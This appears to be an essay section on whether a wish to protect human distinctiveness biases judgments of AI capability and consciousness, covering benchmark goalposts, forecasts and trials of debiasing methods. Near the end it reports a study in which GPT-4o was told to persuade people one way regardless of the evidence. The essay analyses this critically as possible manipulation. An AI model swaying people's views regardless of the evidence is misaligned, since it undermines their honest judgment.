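Claims about capability are easier to check than claims about consciousness, and the longest record of such claims comes from games and mathematics. Bolter (1984) wrote that computers could already beat any amateur at chess. Yet AI programmers found chess "too mechanical and specialized" and wanted their machines to do something more impressive. They had every reason to take credit for a chess program, so it's hard to see their change of standard as a defence of human distinctiveness.

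In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics said it had relied on brute force instead of understanding. *AI Evaluation* (2014) gives a reason to take this complaint seriously. It quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A machine may not need intelligence for the same task, so people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a specialised program can do it. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, though most people had assumed that anyone who played chess that well could do both.

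Progress in mathematics since 2024 has been much harder to dismiss in this way. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model, and to 40.7% by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a score of 94% by September 2026.

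A critic could object that these problems already had known answers, and Todd, a writer on AI, had suspected a large gap between solving such hard problems and having new insights. But in September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

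Few experts had expected this. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid success in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

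Those forecasts were wrong, or at best far too cautious. Anyone who now says that real mathematics consists of choosing interesting questions may have a point, but that wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate.

### When changing a test is legitimate

A machine's success can reveal that a test was poor. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of a task that people thought needed real reasoning ability. GPT-4 did it by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous amount of knowledge, which nobody had known was possible.

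Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a discovery matters. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has some trait, such as general reasoning ability, and that systems with the trait pass a certain test 90% of the time. Let the false-pass rate be how often systems without the trait pass anyway. After a pass,

chance that the machine has the trait = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × false-pass rate).

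| False-pass rate | Chance of the trait after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

If only 5% of systems without the trait pass, the machine probably has it. If 60% pass, the result is weak evidence, and the critic is right to want a better test. If 90% pass, the test is useless, because systems with the trait pass just as often.

The critic needs some reason to think that the false-pass rate is high, such as finding the test questions in the machine's training data or seeing the machine fail when someone changes the names and numbers in them. The assumption that machines can't reason is a bad reason, because a critic who always relies on it will conclude from every pass that the test is easy to pass without reasoning, and so will never learn anything from a test.

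A machine's pass can itself be a reason to doubt a test if the critic was already unsure about it. Suppose the critic initially thought the false-pass rate was equally likely to be 5% or 60%. The machine had a 13.5% chance of passing if the rate was 5% and a 63% chance if it was 60%. After a pass, the chance that the rate is 60% rises from 50% to 63 ÷ (63 + 13.5), or about 82%. But the chance that the machine has the trait also rises, from 10% to about 24%.

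The critic can reasonably lose confidence in the test, as long as they also gain some confidence in the machine. A critic who finds fault with one test after another without ever changing their opinion of the machines can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts.

It also helps to ask whether the critic would apply the new standard to people. Most human proofs combine techniques that other mathematicians invented, and universities award doctorates for them, so a critic who says an AI proof doesn't count for that reason is holding AI to a stricter standard. Turing made a similar point about a machine that writes sonnets. He noted that examiners already question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion". He thought that if a machine could answer such questions about its sonnet equally well, it would be hard to dismiss its answers as a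 simple trick.

A critic can fail this check and still be right, because the same score may mean different things for a person and a program. A person who passes a medical exam almost certainly knows that you can't examine a patient who has left the room. A program might pass and still get this wrong, because it may have been trained on millions of exam questions without any contact with patients. The critic then has a good reason to treat the two differently, and can say what further test the program should pass.

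The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, suggests judging a new standard by whether it leads to new predictions. The idea comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who contrasted research programmes that predict new facts with ones that only explain away their failures. gus1365199's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on François Chollet's theory that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. When Chollet published the theory in 2019, leading models scored about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and a harder version followed in early 2025. A third version, released in March 2026, tests exploration and planning, and both models that gus1365199 lists scored below 0.5% on it.

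Chollet and his colleagues have changed the test repeatedly, but each version commits them to a definite claim about what current machines can't do, which a machine's results can disprove. A critic who only adds "but that isn't real intelligence" makes no claim that can be tested this way.

### Forecasts that were too low

If experts wanted to believe in human uniqueness, they might expect AI to improve more slowly than it does. Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

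Todd's own mistakes show how this can happen without a motive. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often made forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. Todd also did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

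The second mistake gets worse over time. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every few months. Someone who sees it rise to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points each time will predict 12% by the fifth doubling, but the score will be 64%. Forecasters could make the same error about bacteria or compound interest, so it need not come from a threat to their sense of being human.

Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Believing in human uniqueness seems unlikely to make someone underestimate a company's sales, except indirectly, by making them underestimate its products. A general tendency to expect less change would explain both errors.

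Some forecasts were also about right. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, was 40%, almost exactly the real score. Forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, by 20 percentage points. If they had been protecting human pride, they would probably have underestimated AI more in advanced mathematics than in hacking. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed experts' predictions for 32 AI milestones six years after they were made and judged them "just right" on the whole.

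Experts have also revised their views as AI has advanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from mid-2025 and spring 2026 of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity would be level 8. The average rose by 0.20 levels for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The experts revised their views in the direction the evidence pointed, but these changes are small and don't show whether people revised their views enough.

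The same panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). That may be far too low, but "every occupation" is a demanding standard, and nobody can score the forecast yet.

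Forecasting panels could test for the motive with little extra work, since they already record forecasts and score them against outcomes. They would only need to ask members how strongly they identify as human. If those who identify most strongly underestimated AI progress more than others with the same knowledge of the field, but didn't make equally large errors about company revenue, that would be real evidence that the distinctiveness account applies to experts.

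### Expert estimates of danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. If experts played down AI's abilities to protect human pride, they should also play down its dangers, since a weak system can't do much harm. These forecasts don't suggest that experts play down the dangers more than other people do.

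In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, so general pessimism about AI doesn't explain the experts' higher estimate. People who expect a technology to be powerful can expect both great benefits and serious accidents.

Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46% of AI researchers. The public may be more inclined to assume that a machine with feelings will act on them, as readers of the stories about Corion seemed to assume.

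Experts' estimates of the worst dangers depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then.

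An error about capability can become an error about danger. If two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, the one who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, while the one who gives it a 50% chance would estimate 6%. If the first expert underestimated the chance of rapid progress, the effect on the risk estimate would be the same whether the cause was pride or bad arithmetic.

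### Pressures to overrate AI

Experts also have reasons to overestimate machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, discusses "wishful mnemonics", which are terms for human abilities that researchers apply to their programs. If you call a program's method "learning" or name a benchmark after reading comprehension, people tend to assume that the program learns or reads as a person does. Mitchell thinks such language misleads researchers as well as the public. She cites headlines announcing that computers were overtaking humans at reading, when the programs had only scored higher on a particular test.

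Personal attachment can have a similar effect. Blake Lemoine and Richard Dawkins, who both came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, don't seem to have been eager to set machines apart from people. An expert who works with a helpful, friendly program every day may come to like it and then judge its abilities more generously than someone unfamiliar with it would.

Commercial interests can push estimates about AI up or down. A company gains if investors and customers think its models are very capable, which may be one reason company leaders' forecasts were higher than other people's. In this case the optimists were also closer to the truth than most, so a financial motive didn't make them wrong. The same company might prefer low estimates of AI consciousness, because people might object to selling the labour of something that can suffer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division,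 has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He may well have good reasons for this view, and neither his employer's interests nor a philosopher's fondness for humanity is proof of bias.

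## Trials of ways to correct the bias

If a threat to human distinctiveness distorts people's judgments of AI, an exercise or rule might correct those judgments. Researchers have tried several, but they mostly measured whether people felt better or became friendlier towards machines, not whether they judged AI more accurately.

After a training session, a teacher whose school has started using a chatbot to mark essays might feel less threatened, think more highly of the chatbot, or get better at predicting which essays it will mark wrongly. Only the third change is debiasing, which means making judgments more accurate. The first two could happen without it, and could even make her predictions worse if she stopped checking the marks.

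| Method | Tried on reactions to AI or robots? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | Yes, with conflicting results | Threat and favourability |
| Growth beliefs about human minds | Yes | Threat and favourability |
| Contact with robots | Yes | Threat and favourability |
| Hiding who made the work | Yes, for art | Favourability |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Borrowed from research on hiring | Discrimination |
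| Equal test conditions | Yes, in tests of machines | Machines' scores, not people's judgments |
| Considering the opposite | Borrowed from research on social judgment | Bias in weighing evidence |
| Consciousness checklists | Designed for AI, but not as a tested remedy | Features of AI systems |
| Persuasion by a chatbot | Yes | Favourability |

None of the trials with AI or robots described below scored people's judgments against a known answer.

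### Writing about personal values

Self-affirmation means reflecting on something you value, such as your friendships or sense of humour. The psychologist Claude Steele theorised that people who feel secure about their overall worth have less need to defend themselves against any particular threat.

Yam, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, tested this with 400 full-time employees. Half read an article about robots in business and half read one about travel. Everyone then ranked 11 values and characteristics. Some wrote a few sentences on why their top value mattered to them, while the others wrote about why their eighth-ranked value might matter to an average student. Finally, everyone rated how insecure they felt about their jobs.

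| Average job insecurity, 1 to 7 | Wrote about their own top value | Wrote about a student's values |
|---|---|---|
| Article on robots | 3.31 | 4.24 |
| Article on travel | 2.83 | 3.02 |

Without self-affirmation, people who read about robots felt 1.22 points more insecure than people who read about travel. With self-affirmation, which took a few sentences of writing, the gap was 0.48 points, about 60% smaller. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.023).

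Job insecurity is a realistic threat to one's own livelihood, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-affirmation also eases worry about human distinctiveness. It doesn't show whether the calmer employees judged their risk more accurately either, because that depends on how likely they were to lose their jobs. In a separate analysis of 185 US metropolitan areas, Yam and colleagues found no link between the number of industrial robots and unemployment, and they suggest that the insecurity may come largely from how people see robots. But the robot data ended in 2015, and a region's past unemployment is a poor guide to whether a particular accountant will keep her job.

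The researchers did ask how much robotics would affect the future of business, which is closer to a forecast, but only to check that people had understood the article. They also measured insecurity immediately after the writing task. As evidence that the benefits last, Yam and colleagues cite research on minority students' school achievement, where self-affirmation still had an effect a year later. That result is encouraging for self-affirmation in general, but it is weak evidence of how long someone will feel calm about robots.

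A later experiment on AI had a less promising result. For a master's dissertation, *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Nunes (2026) recruited 200 people with work experience. Some wrote about a value that mattered to them at work, and others described their commute. All then imagined an email from management announcing an AI system that might make some of their tasks redundant.

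The people who wrote about their values reported more positive emotions, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't feel reliably more secure in their jobs, trust the system more, or accept it more readily. If anything, their job insecurity was 0.19 points higher. Based on the p value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of about 0.50. Even a fall of 0.12 points would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with roughly half a standard deviation among the employees who read about robots in the earlier experiment.

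Two differences between the experiments might explain their conflicting results. Yam and colleagues' participants did the exercise after reading about robots, whereas Nunes's did it before they knew about the AI system. Nunes also asked about work values, which may have reminded people of what the system could take from them. Her participants felt better but didn't change their minds about AI.

### Teaching that minds can grow

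Another way to reduce threat is to change what people believe about human minds. Someone with a growth mindset thinks abilities and character can develop, while someone with a fixed mindset thinks they mostly can't. A machine that matches people today might seem less of a rival to someone who believes people can keep improving.

Dang and Liu (2022) report that a growth mindset about human minds promotes positive responses to intelligent technology. *Human-robot swarm interaction* describes an experiment that induced either a growth or a fixed mindset in people before they met groups of robots in virtual reality. Those given the growth mindset disclosed more about themselves and behaved less anxiously, at least towards robots that seemed to form a tight-knit group. These findings concern comfort and favourability rather than accuracy, since someone can confide in a robot while badly misjudging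 what it can do.

Other studies have measured people's mindsets instead of trying to change them. In *The Doors of Social Robot Perception*, Allan, Vonasch and Bartneck surveyed 247 US residents and found that those who saw personal qualities as fixed were more anxious about robots. This link remained after adjusting for experience with robots and exposure to science fiction. But the links between mindset and accepting robots were only marginal. People who believe that personality is fixed may also differ from others in many other ways.

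*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* found no direct link between a growth mindset and perceived threat. Students with a growth mindset felt more in control and thought their effort was more worthwhile, and both were associated with a lower sense of threat. The researchers suggest that these students still recognise the risks to their skills and careers but feel better able to cope. If so, a growth mindset could help people cope with an accurate forecast without making them change it.

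Reducing the threat could also introduce a different error. In *Mindsets and mirrors*, people with a growth mindset felt less threatened by AI and, partly for that reason, saw it as more humanlike. A teacher who no longer needs to belittle the marking chatbot might start to assume that it understands her pupils. Her score on a questionnaire about threat would improve even though she had replaced a defensive error with anthropomorphism.

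### Working alongside robots

One approach is to introduce people to robots, since contact between human groups often reduces prejudice. The results so far are not especially encouraging.

Yam and colleagues collected reports over ten days from 118 engineers in India who worked with robots. On days when the engineers worked with robots more, they felt less secure about their jobs. Greater insecurity went with more burnout and more rudeness to colleagues. The engineers also rated their own performance higher on days with more robot use, so contact seems to have made both the robots' usefulness and the threat they posed more obvious, as in Grundke's experiments.

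None of these studies tested contact as a remedy. The engineers weren't randomly assigned to robots each day, and a stressful deadline might have led them to use robots more and also to worry about their jobs. A fair trial would randomly assign some people to use a machine for several weeks, then measure their attitudes and accuracy at the end and again some months later.

Contact with a chatbot gives people information as well as changing how they feel. Someone who uses one for a month learns which questions it gets wrong, and this could improve their predictions about it however threatened they feel. To separate these effects, researchers could give a comparison group the same information in writing, including the chatbot's failures, without letting them use it. If the users' predictions became more accurate than the readers', personal contact would have had an effect beyond that of the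 information.

### Hiding who made the work

All the methods so far try to reduce the motive. Others leave the motive alone and try to stop it from affecting the judgment.

The simplest correction is to hide whether a person or a machine made something. Turing's test works this way, since the judge doesn't know who is answering. The best-known example outside AI is the orchestra audition behind a screen, which Albiston (2012) cites in *Empirically-Based Search Practices*, a presentation on hiring. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse found that screens seemed to help women advance, although many of their estimates were imprecise.

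Hiding the maker removes any label effect, which is useful for a competition that wants to reward the best picture. But it doesn't show that the judges have become less biased, just as a screen at an orchestra audition doesn't change a conductor's opinion of women. The bias could return when judges see the labels again.

Hiding the author can also remove useful information. Suppose that reviewers check computer programs for security flaws, and that programs written by a certain AI model often contain a particular flaw. Reviewers who know which programs the model wrote can look for that flaw first, so hiding the author might make them less accurate. Researchers could test whether hiding the author helps by giving some reviewers labeled programs and others unlabeled ones, then counting the flaws each group missed.

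The method makes little sense for judgments of consciousness. What a being is made of may be relevant evidence, and a judge who sees only a written conversation can rely only on the words, which a chatbot has learned to imitate.

### Settling the criteria first

People who dislike the outcome of a test can usually find something wrong with the test. One safeguard is to have them decide what counts as success before they know who succeeded.

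The best evidence for this comes from Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment. Each participant assessed one applicant for police chief, a man or a woman, who was either streetwise or well educated. Those who assessed a man tended to decide that the job needed whichever strengths he had. This discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

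This closely resembles goalpost shifting, since people in both cases adjust the standard to get the result they want. For AI, a critic could write down in advance which test results would change their mind and by how much. For example, they might put the chance that a model can find new software flaws at 10%, and say they would raise it to 60% if the model found three in a program it had never seen. If the model then found three, the critic could still object, but they would need a better reason than "finding flaws was never real intelligence."

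Committing to criteria in advance doesn't make them good. People can still choose an impossible standard because they want machines to fail, or an easy one because they are enthusiasts. The hiring experiment measured discrimination, not whether participants recognised who would make a good police chief. So the method has good support for preventing one kind of bias, but its effect on the accuracy of judgments about AI is untested.

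### Equal conditions for people and machines

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a gap in scores between people and machines may come from the test conditions instead of a difference in ability. He suggests giving machines the limits people have, giving people the limits machines have, or adapting the task so that each can show what it knows.

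One of his examples concerns pictures that look like meaningless static to people but that an image-recognition program confidently labels as, say, an armadillo. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that the program doesn't see as we do, because the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say that the picture looked like nothing. When experimenters gave them labels to choose from, people often picked the program's answer.

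Testing humans and language models under equal conditions has already changed results in AI research, as when Lampinen retested models on nested sentences. The retest made the comparison fairer, but nobody measured whether readers then judged language models more accurately. Someone determined to dismiss the models could accept the new scores and find another objection.

Equalising conditions doesn't inherently favour machines. If a model gets a thousand attempts at a problem and a mathematician gets one, giving them the same number will reduce the model's advantage. Sometimes unequal conditions are right. A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic program needs to know how the program and the doctors perform under real working conditions, even if only the program can consult a million case reports.

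### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair often does little, because most believe they already are. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried a more specific approach. They proposed that many biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

In two experiments, telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. In one, people with strong views on the death penalty read research about it, and some were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The other examined how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

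The question adapts easily to AI. A critic who calls a mathematics test worthless after a model passes it can ask whether they would have said so if the model had failed. An enthusiast who blames a model's failure on a badly worded question can ask whether they would have noticed the wording if it had succeeded. This technique has a considerable advantage over trying to make people like machines, because it doesn't push everyone towards a higher or lower opinion of them.

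Listing opposing arguments may also work for experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which an initial number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Car experts estimated a car's value after hearing someone else's suggested price, and the suggestion influenced them less if they first listed arguments against it. AI forecasters could be making a similar error if they start from a model's present score and adjust too little. But people can anchor on a price without wanting a particular answer, so a method that reduces anchoring may not overcome pride in being human.

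*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that suggest a complication. People wrote arguments for or against prominent beliefs, an exercise meant to create cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts), and then watched a video of a robot whose intentions were unclear. In both experiments, greater dissonance was associated with attributing more mind to the robot.

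If the discomfort of arguing can affect how much mind people attribute to AI, people asked to consider the opposite view might change their ratings without weighing the evidence any better. A trial would need a comparison group that writes arguments about an unrelated topic. It would also need questions with known answers to check whether forecasts became more accurate, because people who list reasons on both sides may simply forecast 50%.

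### Checklists for consciousness

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) offers a fixed set of criteria for assessing AI consciousness, although there is no known answer to check the results against. It derives 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness. One theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so an assessor would look for a similar arrangement in the machine's design.

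The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system they examined was a strong candidate, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system with these indicators. The indicators mostly concern how a system works, so a chatbot's moving account of its sadness doesn't make it a stronger candidate.

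A checklist can make people's reasons clearer, but their conclusions may still be wrong. Butlin and colleagues made the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Anil Seth and others who think consciousness depends on life would reject that assumption, so they would say that a system with all 14 indicators might still feel nothing. Motivated reasoning can also affect how people judge whether a particular system has an indicator.

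Researchers could still test whether the checklist reduces bias, because the definition of bias used here doesn't require knowing the truth. They could threaten half the participants' sense of human distinctiveness and ask everyone to assess the same machine, some with the checklist and some without. If the threat lowered ratings only among people without the checklist, the checklist would have prevented the bias. The trial wouldn't show whether the ratings made with the checklist were closer to the truth.

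### Persuasion by a chatbot

The largest changes of opinion may come from persuasion rather than debiasing. In an online experiment, about 400 US adults rated how bad it would be to harm a "digital human", a complete computer simulation of a person. Half then had a short conversation with the language model GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one. The other half had a similar conversation about chimpanzees.

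| Average rating, 0 to 100 (a typical human = 100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of harming a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Digital human's capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Badness of harming a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 |

Four exchanges with a chatbot raised concern for digital humans by about 0.6 standard deviations, relative to the change among participants who discussed chimpanzees. Some of the rise probably came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the conversation had an obvious aim and participants then saw their earlier answers and could revise them. The researchers planned to contact participants again after a month to see whether the change lasted.

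People did become more accurate in a narrow sense. The description gave digital humans the full human capacity for suffering, and the average rating moved closer to 100. But digital humans are imaginary and the researchers stipulated their feelings, so this doesn't make people better at judging whether a real machine can suffer.

The chatbot also had instructions to argue for one side regardless of the evidence. If a model with the opposite instructions could lower people's concern just as easily, the conversations would be moving opinion toward whichever side the chatbot was told to argue. The method would be the same in both cases, though people who defend AI's moral status might be tempted to call the first change debiasing and the second manipulation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the chatbot a side on questions where one side is known to be right. If the conversations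 improve judgment, they should move people further when the chatbot argues for the right side.

### Scoring successes and failures

Judgments about capability can show whether a remedy improves accuracy, provided that researchers choose the questions carefully. A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives an AI a 20% chance of solving a problem, then raises the forecast to 60% after an exercise meant to reduce threat.

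| Forecast | Score if AI succeeds | Score if AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The higher forecast reduces the error by 0.48 if the AI succeeds but increases it by 0.32 if it fails. Making this change on every question therefore reduces the total error only if the AI succeeds on more than 40% of them.

If the exercise is tested on ten problems and the AI solves seven, raising every forecast from 20% to 60% cuts the average squared error from 0.46 to 0.22, and the exercise seems very effective. If the AI solves only three, the same change increases the error from 0.22 to 0.30. In neither case have the participants learned anything about which problems AI can solve. Someone who had might forecast 60% for the problems it solves and 20% for the others, for an average squared error of 0.12 on the first set and 0.08 on the second.

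This matters now because most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Almost anything that made people more optimistic about AI in early 2025, including a company's advertising, would have improved many of their forecasts. A remedy tested only on problems that AI went on to solve would likewise appear to work if it made people more optimistic.

### An experiment on threat and remedy

A trial that could show both a motive and a correction would need to vary the threat and the remedy separately. It might go like this:

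1. Half the participants read about humanlike abilities in animals, such as crows that make tools. The other half read about animal migration. Neither text mentions machines, so neither is evidence about what AI can do.
2. Everyone sees the same record of a particular model's answers to ten problems, including several failures.
3. Half of each group list reasons why their impression of the model might be wrong. The others spend the same time listing arguments about an unrelated topic.
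4. Everyone forecasts how likely the model is to solve 40 further problems. The researchers already know that it solved 20 and failed 20, but the participants don't.

Participants would also rate how threatened they feel and how much they like the model, so that the researchers could compare all three outcomes. A pilot study would have to confirm that reading about animals threatens people's sense of human distinctiveness, rather than just worsening their mood. If it doesn't, the researchers would need a different text.

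A threat can bias people's forecasts without changing their average error. Suppose people without the threat give the model a 60% chance of solving each problem, and people under threat give it a 40% chance. Because the model solved exactly half of the problems, both groups have an average Brier score of 0.26, but the threatened group does worse on the problems the model solved and better on those it failed. The researchers should therefore report forecasts and errors separately for each kind of problem, as well as the averages.

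If the remedy removed the 20-point gap between the groups, it would have counteracted the threat. If it also lowered errors on the solved problems without raising them on the failed ones, it would have made people more accurate. If it improved everyone's accuracy equally and left the gap unchanged, it would be worth using, but it would work for reasons unrelated to threat. If people only felt calmer and liked the model more, it would have achieved about as much as the remedies in the trials described above.

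Such a trial would need nearly 800 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the remedy's effect, assuming the threat shifted forecasts by 0.2 standard deviations and the remedy removed the whole shift. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could invite the same people back after a month to forecast the results of a newer model, without repeating the exercise.
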